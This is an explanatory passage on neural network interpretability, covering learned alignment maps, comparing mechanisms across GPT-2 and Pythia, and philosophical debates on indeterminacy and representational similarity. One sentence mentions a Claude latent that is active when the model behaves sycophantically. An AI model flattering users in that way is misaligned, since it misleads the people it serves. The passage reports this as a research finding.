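The accuracy was 100 per cent for models with random weights at every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they can't do the task. The two smallest trained models never learned the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with them, although less accurately than with their untrained versions.

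The largest model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer φ had near-perfect accuracy throughout. Simpler maps needed a trained model to be this accurate. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy, while a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

An apparent finding can also disappear when the maps are more flexible. In a small network trained to compare pairs of items, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept its answers about each pair. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers. They also scored over 80 per cent on the same network before training.

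Geiger and colleagues suggest that such maps are hard to learn in practice. This was true for only one of the three algorithms tested on this task, where accuracy stayed around 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think φ was too small in that case.

### Which maps to allow

Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps make the test meaningless. Researchers have suggested several ways to choose between these extremes.

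The simplest option is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, this came closest to separating models that could do the task from models that couldn't. Geiger and colleagues add that, as of their paper, nobody had found a pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. But some small recurrent networks do. When trained to repeat a sequence, they store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so a symbol that appears twice has both copies on the same line. Linear maps can also contribute to the result themselves. Their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own on the task, and the maps that misled researchers in the stitching experiments were affine.

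Researchers could instead report how accuracy varies with the complexity of the map. The eight-layer map fitted the largest Pythia model equally well before and after training, so its success is no evidence of what the model learned. The one-layer map's success is better evidence because it depended on training. Untrained copies serve as a null baseline, as shuffled pairs do for similarity scores. But researchers have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify another layer. They never resolved the same question for probes, which can learn a task themselves instead of finding what a network has learned. Measures of complexity also depend on how the map is built, since a function that takes eight layers in one design might take only one in another.

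A third suggestion is to require the map to work on new inputs, where a lookup table should fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The perfect scores had also come from held-out sentences, but the same names could appear in training and testing, so an ordinary test set wasn't demanding enough. Failure on new names is not conclusive either, because a better map might have generalised.

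Geiger and colleagues emphasize this third suggestion most. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns it with, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. For instance, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces using the algorithm above should be able to do the same with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang's team in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

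The choice could also depend on how later layers read the information. A layer's weights can pick out a direction in one step, which is a reason to prefer linear maps for information that the next layer uses immediately. But several layers together can read a nonlinear code, and the recurrent networks that repeat sequences show that a network can use one. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between tasks and between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

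One might also require φ⁻¹ to return only activations similar to those the network normally produces. This would exclude the unusual activations that Balogh and Jelasity describe, but it wouldn't exclude a lookup table. If tiny changes to an activation vector don't change the network's answer, each ordinary vector has endless unused vectors beside it that give the same answer. φ⁻¹ could send every exchange that should give "yes" to a vector beside one that an ordinary "yes" input produces. The network's state would be almost normal, but φ would still have supplied the answer.

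### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Testing a network against an algorithm requires someone to propose the algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks use the same mechanism without describing it. They call this relation interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

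Nobody can list every network that implements an unknown mechanism, so the method generates a sample. It finds components that don't affect how a network performs the task, then alters or removes some of them to produce variants that should still use the same mechanism. It then uses a measure based on linear maps to check whether a network's representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same mechanism, the other network is just one more implementation of it, so the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time.

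The method makes n such comparisons for each network. If s is the number of times, out of 2n, that a network's own variant was at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

This is 1 if a network's own variant is closer half the time, and 0 if it always is.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They turned each program into 100 transformers with various architectures. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 for different sorting programs and 0.01 for a sorting program and a counting program, so it reflected how closely the programs were related.

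They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models share one mechanism and the Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model has the same mechanism as a large one, researchers could study the small model instead. For example, the method rated the 160-million-parameter Pythia as equivalent to the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which agrees with the earlier research.

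The low score between families is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design. Those differences could make a model more similar to its own variants than to any model from the other family, even if both families used the same mechanisms. This objection applies less to the test with known programs, because the transformers built from each program had different architectures.

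The method also assumes that the variants cover the range of possible implementations. If the variants differ only slightly from the original network, they will always be closer to it than an independently trained network is, and congruity will be 0 even if the two networks work in the same way. The opposite error can occur if one network's variants are very similar to it and the other network's variants are very different from it. The first network's variants are then always the closer match and the second's never are, which gives a congruity of 1.

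Researchers can use the method without a description of the mechanism, but they need to know which components are involved. For the name task, Sun and Toneva took these from earlier studies. They also had to choose which maps to allow when comparing representations. Because their measure is linear, two networks that use the same algorithm but encode its variables in nonlinearly related ways could appear to have different mechanisms.

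## How much of a match comes from the interpreter

Every way of matching features involves choices, such as which maps to allow, so a match may depend partly on the person comparing the two systems.

The claim that a match depends on the interpreter can mean three things. Pluralism is the view that the interpreter chooses the question and the systems then determine the answer. For example, network A matches network D if we treat scale as arbitrary, but not if we treat it as part of what the network represents. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several answers equally well. The distances between robin, sparrow and salmon, for instance, allow robin to match either x or y, although only one may be right. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that even someone who knew everything about both systems would find nothing that makes one answer right and the others wrong.

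### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The best-known argument for indeterminacy comes from W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator meeting a speaker of an unknown language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the translator can rely only on what the speaker does and what is happening nearby. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. The speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when the animal is an owl. After enough tests, the translator can be confident that the same situations prompt agreement with both sentences, which Quine called having the same stimulus meaning.

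This matches two sentences, but it doesn't show that the words "gavagai" and "rabbit" refer to the same thing. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. A speaker who used "gavagai" for either of these would agree and disagree in exactly the same situations as a speaker who used it for rabbits.

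The translator could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so a "yes" seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole rabbit. But the translator has to ask in the speaker's language, and the phrase for "is the same as" could also have another meaning:

| "Gavagai" | The linking phrase | Answer for the ear and the foot |
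|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | is the same as | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | Yes |
| Rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | Yes |

The translator could also adjust the translations of the words used in any further questions. These adjustments would offset one another, as changes to neighbouring layers of a linear network can. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is always possible. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to find questions that would rule out alternative translations, while Christopher Hookway argued that some alternative would always remain possible, even if it was complex and unnatural.

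### More than a lack of evidence

The labels "dog", "animal on a lead" and "fur near grass" can all fit a latent's responses, but we could tell them apart with a few well-chosen pictures. No picture could distinguish "dog" from "undetached dog part". That alone doesn't make the label indeterminate, because there might be a fact that evidence of this kind can't reveal. Noam Chomsky raised this objection, pointing out that all scientific theories go beyond their evidence and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees.

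Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Two translators could accept the same complete theory of the physical world, and so agree on all the facts about tables and trees and on everything the speaker would say in any situation. They could still produce incompatible translations, and nothing in their shared theory would favour either one. Quine held that physical facts must fix every other kind of fact, as the motion of molecules fixes temperature. Since they don't fix the correct translation, he concluded that there is no correct translation.

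This argument also assumes that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about observable behaviour. Without that assumption, something in the speaker's brain or history might determine whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, and the argument would show only that behaviour alone doesn't determine meaning. Quine anticipated the appeal to the brain and granted that a bilingual's nerves might link each sentence to one translation. He replied that another bilingual's nerves could link them differently, even if the two spoke both languages in the same way. His reply shows that two people can translate differently, but their translations are equally right only if nothing except speech counts.

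Quine's second argument concerns whole theories instead of single words. Two translators could attribute different theories to the speaker that agree on everything observable, so a sentence might be true on one translation and false on the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if stimulus meaning is the only fact about translation, and that anyone who grants this has already accepted indeterminacy. Other critics, including John Searle, object that Quine's conclusion would apply to our own words too, so there would be no definite answer to whether I mean rabbits or rabbit parts, which is hard to believe.

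Quine accepted that people translate successfully. Translators choose "rabbit" because it lets them treat the speaker as someone like themselves and makes conversation easier. In his view, these are good practical reasons, but they come from the translator.

### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson developed Quine's scenario into what he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter works out the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which has the interpreter assume that the speaker is rational and has mostly intelligible beliefs, much like the interpreter's own. If the speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter assumes the speaker believes it is raining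 and infers that the sentence means "It is raining."

Charity sometimes allows more than one interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". Either they use "blue" to mean green and are right about emeralds, or they mean blue and are wrong. Davidson thought that no fact determines which interpretation is right, as long as the interpreter applies one consistently.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) discusses an image classifier that confused snowy landscapes with wolves because all the wolves in its training pictures were in snow. Demichelis likens this to Quine's problem and concludes that we can't hope to fully explain such systems. But much of the difficulty is an ordinary lack of evidence. Pictures of wolves on grass, and of snow without wolves, would show what the system responds to, though not whether its response to an empty snowfield is a correct detection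 of snow or a mistaken detection of a wolf. Calling it a mistake requires a standard, which here comes from the people who labelled the pictures.

Davidson also accepted that reference is not unique. "Rome" could refer to Rome. It could also refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, provided that "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence then stays true or false as before. Davidson compared the two schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

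Some choices in matching networks are like the choice of a temperature scale. Two SAEs can divide the same plane into different sets of latents, just as two scales divide the same range of temperatures differently. The choice between the labels "dog" and "animal on a lead" is different, because they imply different predictions about a dog on a sofa, so at most one of them can be right about a given latent.

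### What inspection adds

David Lewis's 1974 version lets the interpreter know much more. The interpreter starts with all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, and has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Those facts cover Karl's brain as well as his behaviour.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to computers. The starting facts are a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis admitted that nobody could gather all the starting facts about a real person, but Chalmers points out that researchers can come close for an artificial network.

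Researchers can look inside the system they are interpreting, which Quine's translator could not do. Networks A and C have identical outputs, but researchers can tell them apart by their hidden layers. Researchers can also test an interpretation in two ways, which correspond to two families of philosophical theories. Information theories hold that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with under suitable conditions. Use theories hold that a state's content depends on what the system does with it.

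Some interpretations pass both tests. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model keep bringing up the bridge. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers used a linear probe to read whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activity from the "black" pattern to the "white" one, the network made moves better suited to a board with a white tile on that square.

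But these tests don't establish which theory of content is correct, and no complete theory exists yet. Chalmers notes that information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, while use theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave several possible meanings. The problem arises with a latent in Claude that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which was active when the model was being sycophantic. People can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent might reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model uses.

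Inspection may not separate rabbits from rabbit parts either. A direction that correlates with rabbits also correlates with their undetached parts, and amplifying it might only make the model output the word "rabbit", whose meaning is in question. More detailed knowledge of the mechanism could help. Suppose a video model created one record for each rabbit, used the same record for its ear and its foot, and kept that record while the rabbit was behind a bush. "Rabbit" would then be a simpler description of what the record tracks than "rabbit part". A follower of Quine could still ask why the simpler description should be the true one.

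The environment is another source of uncertainty. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Two people with identical internal states, one on each planet, would use the word "water" for different substances. If the same is true of AI systems, two networks with identical weights could represent different things. Chalmers suggests three responses: including the environment in the evidence, considering only content that depends on a system's internal state, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which apply on both planets.

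Even if researchers could match every concept, they would still know little about what the systems believe or want. Two models could have active concepts for "kill" and "humans" while one represents "kill humans" and the other "don't kill humans". Either statement could also be a goal, a belief or a supposition. To capture such differences, Chalmers proposes logging a system's attitudes to whole propositions, but says current methods are far from able to do this.

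### Positions in a state space

Philosophers argued about how to compare concepts between neural networks long before SAEs existed. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces the argument to Paul Churchland, who proposed that the brain represents things as patterns of activity across its neurons, each a position in a high-dimensional state space. He thought we could compare how two people represent an object by comparing its positions in their state spaces.

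Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that Churchland's proposal gives no workable account of when two contents are the same. A position in a state space has meaning only relative to that space's dimensions, so two people could have the same concept only if their state spaces were identical. That never happens, because brains differ in their neurons and connections, and people differ in their experiences. To compare positions in different spaces, we would first have to know what each dimension stands for, which is itself a question about content that the proposal was supposed to answer.

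Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) compared neural networks without matching their dimensions. They trained the networks on the same categorisation task, with different input encodings and numbers of hidden units, then compared the distances between inputs in each network's hidden layer. The networks arranged the inputs in similar ways, so Laakso and Cottrell concluded that the networks had learned similar representations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) later developed from this approach. Churchland considered the method a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, since people would need only similar concepts, not identical ones.

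Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that Churchland's way of comparing distances didn't answer their question, which was whether two representations have similar meanings. In one of their examples, one person's space has a dimension for loyalty and another's does not. The similarity between their concepts of a dog then depends on how much weight loyalty gets.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the first person represents only size, with values of 3 for dogs, 4 for wolves and 7 for horses, so dogs are closest to wolves. The second person also represents loyalty, with values of 5, 1 and 4. If we multiply the loyalty values by a weight w, the squared distance from dog to wolf is 1 + 16w², and from dog to horse it is 16 + w². Dogs are then closer to wolves if w is below 1 and to horses if it is above 1.

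This is less of a problem for artificial networks. Their activations have definite sizes, so researchers don't have to invent a weight for loyalty. They can measure distances between the activations themselves or between their effects on the output. The two measures may give different results, as the similarities between latents do, but each result is definite. The loyalty example therefore supports pluralism more than indeterminacy.

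Fodor and Lepore's other example is harder to answer. One person represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs and other animals could each have the same position in both spaces, so all the distances would agree. The two people would still represent dogs differently, and no choice of metric would reveal the difference.

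### One pixel, the same geometry

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built systems with this problem. They began with two simple systems that measure the similarity of points x and y as

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) and x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖).

The first formula depends on the distance between the points (σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance), and the second depends on the angle between them. The points (1, 1) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction, so their similarity under the second formula is 1, the maximum. Under the first, it is only 0.02 if σ is 1. In an invented dataset of birds and bicycles, nearby points also lay in similar directions, so the two systems' similarities were highly correlated. The correlation was low in another invented dataset, of dogs and aeroplanes.

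They then trained a VGG-16 image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. For a second network, they added a single pixel to each training picture, positioned so that classes far apart in the first network had pixels far apart in the picture. The second network classified pictures with the pixel perfectly, but did no better than chance without it.

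On test pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the test pictures had no pixel, and when the distances between pixel positions didn't follow the distances between the classes.

Dujmović and colleagues also arranged small patches to match the distances in recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied on the patches agreed with the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did. In a final experiment, they positioned the pixels by category instead of using recordings, with related categories closer together. Human faces were near animal faces, for example, and living things were far from objects. The network that relied on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did.

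Real datasets have similar hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and both differ from ships in these properties. A network that used texture could therefore have a similar geometry to one that used shape. Dujmović and colleagues don't show that this explains any earlier finding, since that would require identifying the property responsible. Their results support underdetermination, because the geometry fits more than one account of what the networks respond to, and removing the pixel shows which account is right.

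According to one form of holism, representations get their meaning from their relations to one another, so two systems with the same geometry represent things similarly by definition. Dujmović and colleagues point out that even holists have to explain why the similarity changes with the test pictures. Holism also leaves out which property of the world a system responds to, which most psychologists and neuroscientists want to know.

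The same difficulty arises in establishing shared meaning between people and AI. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the gavagai argument to warn that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't show that it means what we mean. They argue that mutual understanding should rest on shared conceptual structure, but acknowledge that a model with similar representations may still not use human concepts the way people do. So they also recommend connecting words to perception and letting people and AI systems correct misunderstandings as they interact.

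### More than one good description

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network has no one true division into parts. They compare this with biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another breaks it down into the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

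This position is pluralist, but researchers can still make mistakes under it. Once they have chosen a purpose, experiments can show that one division serves it better than another. Sutter's team showed that researchers lose this check if they allow unrestricted maps. That result is a reason to restrict the maps, but it doesn't support the view that there is nothing to find.

### What the world contributes

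Realists hold that some matches are correct regardless of who makes them. One of their arguments is that the systems learn from the same world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses this shared source to explain why separately trained models have similar structure. Words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" occur together in texts because people encounter those things together, and photographs contain the same patterns. The paper suggests that this causal connection with the world could also give a language model's words their meaning.

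A causal connection between words and things could rule out some strange interpretations. People say "Rome" because of events involving Rome, not because of events 100 miles to the south. But the connection can't rule out interpreting a word for rabbits as a word for rabbit parts, because every event that involves a rabbit also involves its parts.

The paper rejects the stronger idea that shared structure reveals reality at its most fundamental level. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese are both close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. Some shared concepts also reflect how people perceive things. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, the water will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models trained on human data could share the concepts "hot" and "cold" because people share them, even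 if those concepts don't mark a basic division in nature.

Another realist argument appeals to natural kinds. Lewis later proposed that some properties mark real similarities, and that an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it takes words to refer to those properties. Natural latents are one attempt to define such concepts mathematically. Without some such preference, we would have to take concepts like Nelson Goodman's "grue" seriously. In the paper's version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue.

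Whether "green" or "grue" looks simpler depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", "green" seems more natural because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But Goodman also defined "bleen", with the two colours exchanged. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green things as those that are grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050.

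For a neural network, researchers can choose between the labels "green" and "grue" without relying on vocabulary. The two labels predict different activations for an emerald first observed in 2051, and researchers can test them now by checking whether anything in the network depends on the date. If nothing does, the latent will still respond to green things after 2050, and "grue" is the wrong label.

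Third, realists argue that if an interpretation correctly predicts how a system will behave in new situations, this is evidence that it describes something real. Geiger and colleagues ask for the same kind of evidence when they require explanations to generalise. Chalmers adds that an account of a system's goals and its model of the world can reveal patterns that would be hard to find in a description of its algorithm. He doesn't claim that such accounts are the only correct ones, and he accepts that a description of the algorithm will often give better predictions.

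Predictive success is a reason to choose the label "dog" over "animal on a lead", but not over "undetached dog part", because "dog" and "undetached dog part" lead to the same predictions. This matters less for matching two networks than for labelling one. Researchers can check whether two latents, one in each network, are active on the same pictures and have the same effects on the output without choosing between "dog" and "undetached dog part". They need to choose only if they want to say what the latents represent.
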